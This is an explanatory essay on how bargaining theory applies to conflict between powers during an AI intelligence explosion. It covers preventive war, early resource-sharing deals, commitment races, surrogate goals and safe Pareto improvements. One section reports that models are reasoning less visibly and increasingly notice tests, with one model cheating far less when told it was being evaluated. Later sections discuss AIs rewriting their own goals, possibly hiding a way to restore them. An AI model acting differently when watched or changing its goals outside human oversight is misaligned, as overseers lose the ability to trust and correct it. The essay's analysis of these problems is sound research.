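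If the powers do analyze data differently, sharing their secrets may not prevent a war. Suppose A and a tough B have the same facts, but A's forecasting methods give A a 60% chance of winning and B's methods give A only 40%. A then expects 0.50 from a war and B expects 0.55, so no division satisfies both. They would also need to agree on a forecasting method. Goldstein suggests designing AIs to analyze information in ways similar to humans, and rival powers could try designing their AIs to analyze it in ways similar to each other.

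### Reading the minds of current AIs

The best evidence on how well anyone can inspect an AI's mind comes from developers and governments trying to oversee current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

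Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task. They learn less from it if the model can do hard tasks without writing down its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

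Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In one AISI test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, though it didn't necessarily act differently each time. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of Anthropic audits, in which an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, these states linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

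A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated, then added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

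Behavior like this would undermine DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating programs. If a boxed copy can tell that it is in a box, its good behavior there is weak evidence about what the original will do. The inspectors would instead have to understand the copy's internals, to which they would at least have full access. The 43% figure suggests that internals can reveal things a model doesn't write down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

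Developers haven't built today's models to be readable by a rival, and a superintelligence might be able to design a successor that is. The evidence is more worrying for the early period that Clifton describes, since models are becoming both more capable and harder to read.

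## Shifting power and promises that cannot bind

Two sides that have no secrets from each other may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. The rising side would gladly promise to be generous later in exchange for peace, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining side can foresee this, so it may start what political scientists call a preventive war, attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

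Powell's 2006 article focuses on commitment problems of this kind. In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits. In each period they can agree on how to divide that period's benefits, but they cannot bind themselves to any later division. Either side can go to war at any time, which destroys part of the stream and permanently decides who gets the rest.

### When it pays to attack early

Suppose the declining side would win a war with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 from the next period on, and that fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, measured as a share of the whole stream. It expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting now and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting later.

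To prevent an attack, the rising side can hand over everything in the present period. It can't credibly promise a share of the future as well, because we assume that it will dictate the terms once it is strong, when the declining side would gain nothing by fighting and would have to accept getting nothing. If the future carries a share w of the total weight, waiting is worth at most 1 − w to the declining side. It therefore attacks if w is more than 60%, even though both sides know the odds exactly.

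The threshold depends on which side makes the offers in later bargaining. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later handbook chapter, Powell has the rising side make them all, as in this example. In the 2006 version of preventive war, the declining side makes them, so it only has to leave the rising side what that side could get by fighting. If war lowers the rising side's payoff by 0.1 too, that side expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a later war, and the declining side can keep 0.2. Waiting is then worth up to 1 − 0.8w, and the declining side attacks only if w, the weight on the future, is above 75%.

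Powell also showed that, whichever side makes the offers, bargaining fails and war follows if power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. He measured the shift by how much more the rising side could get from a war later than from a war now. In the example, the rising side could get 0.4 now and 0.8 later, and peace saves 0.2. Multiplying the later figure by w makes the shift 0.8w − 0.4, which exceeds 0.2 when w is above 75%, the same threshold as before.

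A slow shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size. Suppose both sides always put 20% of the weight on the present period and 80% on the future. If the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in a single period, the rising side would have to hand over twice the present period's benefits to prevent an attack, which is impossible. If that chance instead falls by 0.1 per period, the rising side can keep the peace, even if it never offers more than it has to.

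| Period | Declining side's chance of winning | What it expects from fighting | Share of this period's benefits that keeps it from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 5 onward | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

At the start, the payments are worth a total of 0.4 to the declining side, exactly as much as a war. It gets nothing from the fifth period on, but by then it is too weak to do anything about it.

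It also helps if the rising side can give more at the start. Powell's examples are borrowing and foreign aid. A country ahead in AI could perhaps give its rival chips or a copy of its best model, which would also make the coming shift in power smaller.

### First strikes, concessions and the cost of staying armed

Powell traced two other causes of war to sudden shifts in power. One is the advantage of attacking first. Suppose either of two equal powers would win 65% of the time if it struck first, and a war destroys 20% of the prize. The attacker expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize, and no division gives both sides that much. Both would still do better with an even split, worth 0.50 to each, than with a war in which each was equally likely to strike first, worth 0.40 to each. But a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power toward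 the rival.

The other is a concession that makes the rival stronger, as when states bargain over high ground. Fearon had shown that a side can make many small concessions without war, as long as each one changes the odds of winning only slightly. Powell calculated that if a war destroys 20% of the benefits, a single concession has to improve the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Few mountain passes would improve it that much, but letting a rival finish one more generation of AI might.

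A side may also attack because it would rather fight than keep paying to deter its opponent. Suppose two equal powers split benefits worth 1, but each must spend 0.15 on weapons for as long as the peace lasts. Peace is then worth 0.35 to each. War is worth 0.4 if each has an even chance of winning everything, loses 0.1 in the fighting, and can disarm after a victory. Mutual disarmament would be worth 0.5 to each, but only if each could trust the other to stay disarmed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, Eisenhower wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

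### Why these wars last

A war over hidden strength should end once fighting has taught each side enough about the other. Fighting doesn't solve a commitment problem this way, because the declining side already knows what it fears. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, argues that the declining side will usually fight on until it has either prevented its decline or suffered it. A ceasefire that leaves the rising side intact lets it resume its rise, so no offer it makes is credible while it can still recover. Reiter (2010), in *How Wars End*, similarly explains that some countries refuse limited terms and pursue absolute victory against appalling odds because they fear the enemy would break any settlement.

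The side under attack may become just as unwilling to settle. According to Weisiger, leaders who start preventive wars often wrongly believe that their opponent has hostile plans. An opponent that had no such plans takes the talk of future danger as an excuse and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature. It may then insist on unconditional surrender.

Weisiger tested the argument on 77 wars between states. As a proxy for how much one side had to fear, he used the change in the two sides' relative capabilities in the years before each war. The table shows his estimates for wars that followed a small shift (the 10th percentile) and a large one (the 90th), with all other variables at their medians.

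| | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under 2 months | About half a year |
| Wars lasting over a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars with over 100,000 battle deaths | Under 1% | About 10% |

The difference is greater for wars that end in a settlement. After a small shift in power, a typical war settles in about three months. After a large shift, Weisiger's model predicts that fewer than a quarter of wars settle within two years. But conquest comes sooner after large shifts, perhaps because a side that fears decline gambles on a quick victory.

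The pattern fits the theory, though the measure is indirect because Weisiger recorded shifts that had already happened and the theory is about shifts that leaders expect. The link between shifts and a war's length or deadliness also falls short of statistical significance when he leaves out control variables such as terrain.

Civil wars last longer. Powell reports that a quarter last at least a decade and a tenth last over 25 years. By then the fighters surely know each other's strength, which counts against hidden information as the main cause but doesn't prove that shifting power is. The strongest statistical support Powell found for shifting power comes from American state politics, where parties lock in their policies when they expect to lose control. He called the importance of shifting power in practice "an open question".

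### Shifts during an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Forethought's forecast that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. They worry that one state could very quickly gain a decisive advantage that others would find hard to predict. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, governments may also disagree about who is ahead. A cyberattack may even have disabled part of a country's forces without its government knowing.

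An explosion would also make the present worth little compared with the future, which leaves the rising side with little to offer now. Suppose the present holds only 1% of the total value. If the rising side will later dictate terms, the declining side in the first example would attack even if it expected its chance of winning to drop only from 50% to 49%. If the declining side could instead keep everything saved by avoiding war, it would attack only if it expected its chance to drop by at least about 21 points. Peace may therefore depend heavily on how the powers expect to bargain after the shift, and promises about that bargaining are as hard to rely on as any others.

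These calculations assume that war costs the declining side only 0.1. If it cost more than 0.5, a side with even odds would never attack. Leaders who care mainly about their own cities would probably put the cost of a nuclear war well above that. The calculations also assume that a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas bombing data centers might only delay a rival.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AIs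 were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Fear of a rival's AI progress could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

AI could threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent if it could find the rival's missile submarines or shoot down all its missiles. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of losing a deterrent can make states quick to attack, even if the fear is unjustified.

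Secrecy makes shifts in power more dangerous. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts result from military investments rather than economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to prevent. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A government that moved most of its computing power into automated AI research would be making this kind of investment, and could perhaps hide it more easily than a missile factory.

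A leading power could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would get such an advantage and want to use it. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, restraint might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. That is a reason to start showing restraint while the outcome is still in doubt.

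### Dealing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes that the powers agree to share future resources before they know who will win the race. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will control 1.

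Each side has logarithmic utility, so multiplying its resources by ten always adds the same amount of value. On this scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the even gamble between them is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. An equal split gives each side 5,000 units. If each side insisted only on its minimum of 100, they would have 9,800 left to bargain over.

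| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Left over once both have their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the race as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the leader wants more than half. Some deal is still better for both sides until the outcome is certain, but the terms favor the leader more and more.

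Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the expected surplus whatever the starting odds, though one might expect the side that is behind to wait for its luck to change. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and news tomorrow will move this to 81% or 99% with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 today but will average only about 4,570 tomorrow, because bad news for the weaker side lowers it more than good news raises it.

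If the sides always split the surplus evenly, the leader would get 6,989 units by settling today. Waiting gives it a gamble worth about 7,490, so it prefers to hold out. But the weaker side could offer the leader 7,500 today and keep 2,500, which is more than the roughly 1,350 it can expect from waiting. Both should therefore settle at once, provided they agree on the odds and the deal will hold.

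The large surplus comes entirely from the powers' dislike of risk. Two risk-neutral powers would each value an even gamble between 10,000 and 1 at about 5,000, so an equal split would gain them nothing unless the race wasted resources or could lead to war.

### Objections to early deals

Forethought accepts that, even after an early deal, a power confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and that sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to it afterwards. But the dislike of risk that makes the deal attractive also weakens the temptation to break it. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, a power with 5,000 units and logarithmic utility would break the deal only if it thought it had more than about a 92% chance of getting all 10,000. A risk-neutral power would do so at slightly better than even odds. The deal therefore needs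 a way to keep the chance of successful cheating low, such as limits on how fast either side may grow or AI systems that carry out its terms. Forethought is unsure whether this is possible but more hopeful than not.

The powers might also sign away most of the future before they understood what it was worth. Forethought suggests limiting how much an early deal can commit, or letting an agreed future AI model cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. The powers could also agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate, much as the Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But near the end of the period, each side would have reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, which would bring back the problem the deal was supposed to solve.

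In a forum reply to Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone can yet say what a wise deal would be. He suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people or AIs to interpret them fairly later. This would avoid some early mistakes, but it makes the choice of interpreter crucial, because a power that has become stronger than the others will want to interpret the principles itself.

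Another commenter, OscarD, would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each, because two separate camps might keep threatening each other and waste resources competing for space. If neither side had its own system, neither could pull ahead in the way Powell's model requires. OscarD concedes that the idea is far outside current politics.

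Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement that they can do it safely, and that they could decide later what it should do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a state's own interest. Forethought's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how likely losing control of the AI would have to be for both sides to prefer a moratorium. Each side starts with 10 units, which is worth 1 on the logarithmic scale, while an even race is worth 2. If losing control left both sides with 1 unit, they would prefer to stay as they are only if they put the chance of losing control above 50%. If losing control killed everyone, a much smaller chance would be enough.

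In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. A month earlier, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with about $53 billion in investments, but Rendall and colleagues think that China as a whole doesn't yet seem determined to race.

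A moratorium that held would prevent the shift in power, so neither side would have to compensate the other for it. But a country that secretly broke it might gain more than it could in an open race, because its rivals would have stopped. Each side would therefore have to watch for hidden projects, and a government might attack on suspicion, before it had proof.

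## Delay and clashing demands over which deal to make

Even if two powers had no secrets from each other, expected no shift in power and trusted each other's promises, they would still have to choose a deal. In the earlier example, where A would win a war with probability 0.6, both sides preferred any deal that gave A a share between 0.50 and 0.75 to fighting. A wants 0.75 and B wants A to get 0.50. While they argue, they keep paying for weapons and get none of the benefits of an agreement.

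### When the sides agree at once

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that fully informed sides can agree without delay. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a prize. Suppose each round of delay makes the prize worth 10% less to both. Let v be the share a side gets when it is its turn to propose. The other side could refuse and propose next, which is worth 0.9v to it now, so it will accept 0.9v. The proposer therefore keeps v = 1 − 0.9v, which makes v about 0.53.

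Both sides can work this out beforehand, so they settle on the first offer. If they exchange offers faster, so that each round of delay reduces the deal's value by only 1%, the first proposer's share falls to about 0.5025 and going first hardly matters. Patience matters more. If a round of delay reduces the deal's value by 20% for B but only 10% for A, A gets about 0.71 by proposing first.

The result depends on each side knowing how much delay hurts the other, and on both being free to accept any split. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, mentions a later finding by Motty Perry and Philip Reny that even with full information, the sides may delay if they can choose when to make offers and need time to react to them.

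### Why a long future can delay a deal

Fearon's model has only two workable deals, and each side prefers a different one. Until one side gives way, both lose out by having no deal. They then carry out the deal they chose, but either can cheat for a while before the other notices. If one side catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

Political scientists had argued that a long future helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agreed that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but he argued that it also makes better terms worth more, so each side has reason to hold out longer for them.

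In one of his examples, each side gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers and 0 from the other deal, and loses 5 a year until they agree. Both sides discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of settling within a year, and the average wait is one year. In general, the average wait is s/(r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)), where s is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' yearly losses without a deal, and r is the discount rate.

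The table extends the example to more patient sides. It assumes that a cheat gets 2 a year until the other side notices.

| Yearly discount rate | How long cheating could go unnoticed before it pays | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 12.5 years | 1 year |
| 1% | About 125 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | About 1,250 years | 100 years |

In every row, the standoff wastes about 9% of the gains from cooperation as the sides themselves value them, because patient sides mind each lost year less. People who had to live through a hundred years of it might consider the loss greater.

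Powers that want to divide up space permanently might be extremely patient. If they lost only a billionth of the value by waiting a year, the formula would give an average wait of 100 million years. So caring about the very long run doesn't by itself make anyone hurry to agree. The figure isn't a forecast, since something would surely interrupt the standoff first, and the powers would have more than two deals to choose from.

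Fearon found some support for his argument in case studies. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne saw little evidence that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. In other negotiations, states got stuck over who would back down. Fearon also thought that hard bargaining might help explain the early Cold War arms race. However, states may negotiate seriously only when they already expect to be able to enforce a deal. As Fearon pointed out, studies of serious negotiations will therefore tend to make enforcement look easier than it is.

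### Does thinking faster help?

Superintelligent negotiators could exchange an enormous number of offers in a day. This would help in Rubinstein's model, where the only obstacle is the time between offers. It may not help in a standoff, where each side waits for the other to tire of having no deal. If the harm from having no deal builds up over years, a side that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait years to see whether its opponent will give way.

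Fast technological change could shorten the wait, though. Suppose that each week during an intelligence explosion, there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough or a war will make a deal impossible. In Fearon's model, this chance adds to the discount rate, so the average wait in the example drops to about a week. The longest standoffs are therefore more likely after technology has stabilized and nobody expects to gain or lose much by waiting another year.

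The powers could also offer compromises between the two deals. With full information, this usually brings agreement at once. If the sides have private information, the outcome depends on the model. In some models, agreement becomes immediate as delay does less harm, while in others the wait grows without limit because a tough side has to hold out longer to prove that it is tough. Fearon cites a result by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul that if the sides are unsure of each other's bargaining strategies, making offers faster leads to the same kind of standoff under almost any procedure, with each side waiting for the other to concede.

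Fearon worked through an example in which each side loses between 1 and 2 units a year without a deal, and only that side knows its exact loss. At a discount rate of 10%, a side losing 1.5 a year gives up after about 4 years, and one losing 1.1 gives up after about 17. AIs that could prove their losses to each other wouldn't need to wait to find out which would hold out longer, but each might still be unsure what the other had committed itself to do.

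The powers have less to argue about when a deal is shorter. Fearon found that the sides settle sooner if the gains from cooperating will last only a limited time. This is a reason to divide resources for ten years rather than forever, as long as the first ten years don't determine who will be stronger when they renegotiate.

### Demands that can't both be met

A power may try to win a standoff in advance by making itself unable to back down. Suppose A and B are splitting 100 units, and each can bind itself to demand 60 or 40 before it knows what the other has done. If both demand 60, they fight a ruinous war. If both demand 40, they share the 20 left over. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

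| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A thinks there is a chance p that B will demand 40, A expects 60p from demanding 60 and 50p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 10p, from demanding 40. The higher demand is better if p is above 80%. If each side is 90% sure that the other will demand 40, each expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40. Both then demand 60 and get nothing.

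Accurate beliefs would greatly reduce the danger. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each demands 60 a fifth of the time, so their demands clash only 4% of the time. But if they play this game only once, with most of the universe at stake, neither side can learn from earlier rounds how likely the other is to yield.

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) gives a similar example with two AIs. Each can lock its successor into demanding 60% of something, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but it might worry that a rival who knew this would demand more, since doing so would be safe.

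### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that AIs may rush into such commitments before thinking them through. His argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent will make threats it expects to work and give in to threats when resisting would be worse. When two of these agents meet, each will want to commit first so that the other has to take its commitment as given.

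The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless both drivers do it at once, in which case they crash.

How early an agent commits in the race depends on how little it knows at that point, rather than on clock time. If B learns that A has committed to accepting no less than 60, B's best response is to take 40. But if B has already bound itself to 60 without studying A, A's commitment can no longer influence it. An AI that is very good at predicting its rivals may therefore choose not to predict them until it has made its own demands. As a group, the AIs would do better to learn more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

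Superintelligent powers may clash even if they only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other judges demands by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both well-known accounts of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The results can differ a lot. Suppose A can use all 100 units but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50, since 50 × 50 is the largest product available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A insists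 on 66.7 and B on 50, each demand is backed by a respectable theory of fairness, but together they exceed the 100 units available.

Kokotajlo considered the objection that people rarely make devastating threats today. He replied that an AI could commit itself just by changing its code, whereas people can't take on a lifelong commitment at will. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and a bad reputation may matter less to them. He said he held his claims weakly and wasn't certain the problem was big.

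### How an AI could bind itself

A commitment influences a rival only if the rival believes it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that AIs built like today's will easily convince each other, since two AIs trained in different ways may understand each other less well than two humans do. Even a thorough inspection of an AI might miss something it had secretly set up in its surroundings beforehand.

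Leskelä suggests that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. Verifying an AI's intentions takes work from both sides. A potential trading partner has a reason to do that work, but the target of a threat can refuse. Refusing is only a partial defense, because the threatener might unwisely have committed itself to the threat anyway.

Simple automatic devices are an exception, since a rival can understand them without inspecting the mind behind them. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement, but it told almost no one, so the system lost much of its value as a deterrent. Such devices suit destructive threats better than complicated trades, so the powers might be able to make crude threats credible before they can make a carefully worded compromise credible.

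An AI could also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI may rewrite its own goals to promise, threaten and bargain more effectively. In their story, an AI starts out caring only about making paperclips, then rewrites its goals to give weight to its programmers' desires and to the flourishing of humanity. Later it gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know. This last change serves the goals it had just before, because nobody now has a reason to blackmail it.

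An AI would usually do this only if it expected the change to serve its current goals, it cared how other agents treated it, and those agents could see at least part of its goals. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change, so the argument applies mainly to a world with several powers.

In the example with 100 units, A could rewrite itself so that it would rather be ruined than accept less than 60. This gets it 60 if B is still free to accept 40. If B has also rewritten itself to insist on at least 60, no division is left that both prefer to war. A also has to convince B that it won't change back. The AI that Miller and colleagues describe worries that it may have hidden from itself a mechanism for restoring its old goals, and a rival would have even more reason to worry.

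Miller and colleagues also expect AIs under extreme competition to end up with nearly the same goals, because each gives up a little more of its original goals in return for better treatment from the others. They might still clash. Two AIs that each mainly want to survive have similar goals, but each wants a different AI to survive.

### Would wise agents refuse greedy demands?

A natural reply is that a wise agent would never reward greedy commitments. Suppose B will fight rather than accept less than half, and A knows this before it makes any demand. A can't gain by binding itself to 60, so it asks for 50. If every superintelligence reasons this way, greedy commitments bring no gain, so nobody makes them.

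This works if A understands B's policy before committing. But A may have bound itself earlier, when it thought B would probably give in. B then has to choose between rewarding A and fighting a ruinous war, and if its policy is never to give in, it fights. B's refusal is also a commitment, made without knowing A's. A may also think it deserves 60, and so see B as the greedy one.

More intelligence would help the powers foresee these problems, and they might decide not to make demands until they understood bargaining better, but each would still have to trust the others to wait. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an AI could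 resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Commitments in layers

Clifton suggests that agents could plan for a clash by making commitments in layers. If their initial demands are incompatible, they move to a second bargaining process, and if that fails, to a third.

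Whether this helps depends on what the later layers are. Suppose that after two demands for 60, A and B play the same game again, and that a second clash means ruin. In the random equilibrium, the second game is worth 48 to each. In the first game, demanding 60 therefore gives 60 if the other side yields and 48 if it doesn't, while demanding 40 gives 50 and 40 in the same two cases. Both sides will demand 60 the first time, so the extra layer leaves the chance of ruin at 4%.

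A later layer helps if it adds something new, such as time to learn about each other or a procedure that both sides already accept, like tossing a coin. The sides must also notice the clash before they start carrying out their threats. Agreeing on a procedure may be easier than agreeing on a division, but a side that expects to do badly under the procedure will object to it, so some of the original dispute comes back.

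### Fairness rules that make greed unprofitable

Two sides with different ideas of fairness have options besides giving in or fighting. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that a side accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from a deal the first side considers fair.

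In his example, two agents can get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each by not cooperating at all. You think 12 each is fair. The other agent sincerely thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept that split, you reward it for having a skewed idea of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for it, because it gets less than the 12 it would get under your terms. It can accept too, because you get less than the 11 it thinks you deserve. You both lose something by disagreeing, but you both still get more than 8.

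Yudkowsky suggested preparing a series of such offers, each worse for both sides, and stopping if the terms become too lopsided. A side can get a similar effect by refusing at random. In the dispute between the two bargaining solutions, A wants 66.7 and B thinks A should get 50. If B accepts A's demand slightly less than 75% of the time, A expects slightly less than 50 from it and would do better to ask for 50. But if A sincerely holds the other theory of fairness and won't change its mind, the two still fight about a quarter of the time.

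In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader proposed giving each side whatever the other thinks it deserves. In his example, the sides would get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Other commenters objected that a side's demand would then affect only the other side's payoff, so a side could exaggerate what it was owed, or use its idea of fairness as a threat, without lowering its own payoff. The penalty in Yudkowsky's rule wastes some value, but it also discourages exaggeration.

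The rule assumes that each side has some idea of a fair outcome. Yudkowsky called this idea "magical" because he wasn't trying to say what a fair outcome should be. The rule also assumes that each side can estimate the other's gains, including what that other side could get elsewhere. And it deters only rivals who learn about it before fixing their demands.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra concern that a power gives its AI so that rivals will target that concern with threats instead of something valuable. Clifton's example is simulating clouds. Suppose power A builds its AI to dislike simulated clouds slightly more than the loss of a city. A rival that wants something from A can then threaten to simulate clouds rather than to bomb the city. If A doesn't give in and the rival carries out the threat, the city is unharmed.

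Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

The rival has a reason to switch only if A is at least about as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one, and if carrying it out would be no worse for the rival. The rival must therefore be able to check that A's AI really cares about clouds. But if A sets its demands knowing that it has only clouds to lose, it may demand more, and the rival would do better to go back to threatening the city. DiGiovanni therefore suspects that a power may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that the AI setting its demands already cares about the clouds.

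A surrogate goal redirects threats, but it doesn't stop a rival that wants to seize A's territory or computers for their own sake. It may also conflict with other safety rules. For example, an AI company might sensibly forbid its AI to change its own goals without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that if a war killed the humans, the AI could then never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for cases where the AI can't ask anyone.

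### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of "safe Pareto improvement", a term that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. An ordinary Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one changes how the sides bargain so that every side ends up at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however each was going to bargain. The sides can adopt one without agreeing on a fair division or even knowing what demands they will make.

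For example, two powers could agree to bargain just as they otherwise would and, if they fail to reach a deal, to simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. The powers would need a way to bind the loser, as with a lottery for an indivisible prize, and would need to give the simulation honest information about their strength.

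DiGiovanni gives another example, in which A and B negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands 50% of the influence over those values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause committing it to try to take over without using a doomsday device if the other has a similar clause and their demands still clash. This would make a failed negotiation less destructive without either side lowering its demand.

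Making failure less destructive can encourage larger demands. Suppose a clash in the game with 100 units would now leave each side with 30 instead of 0. Demanding 60 is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will demand only 40 is above 50%, instead of 80%. If each side puts that chance at 70%, both now demand 60 and get 30 each, whereas without the safeguard both would have demanded 40 and got 50 each. The change is safe only if the sides don't raise their demands in response.

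A side will therefore want assurance that its rival won't become greedier. DiGiovanni distinguishes two forms of this assurance. Under "participation independence", a side makes the same demands as it would if its rival hadn't joined the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", which is stricter, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known all along that its rival wouldn't join. A side that demands 60 whether or not its rival joins satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it chose 60 only because it expected the rival to join. DiGiovanni is unsure whether the stricter condition is necessary.

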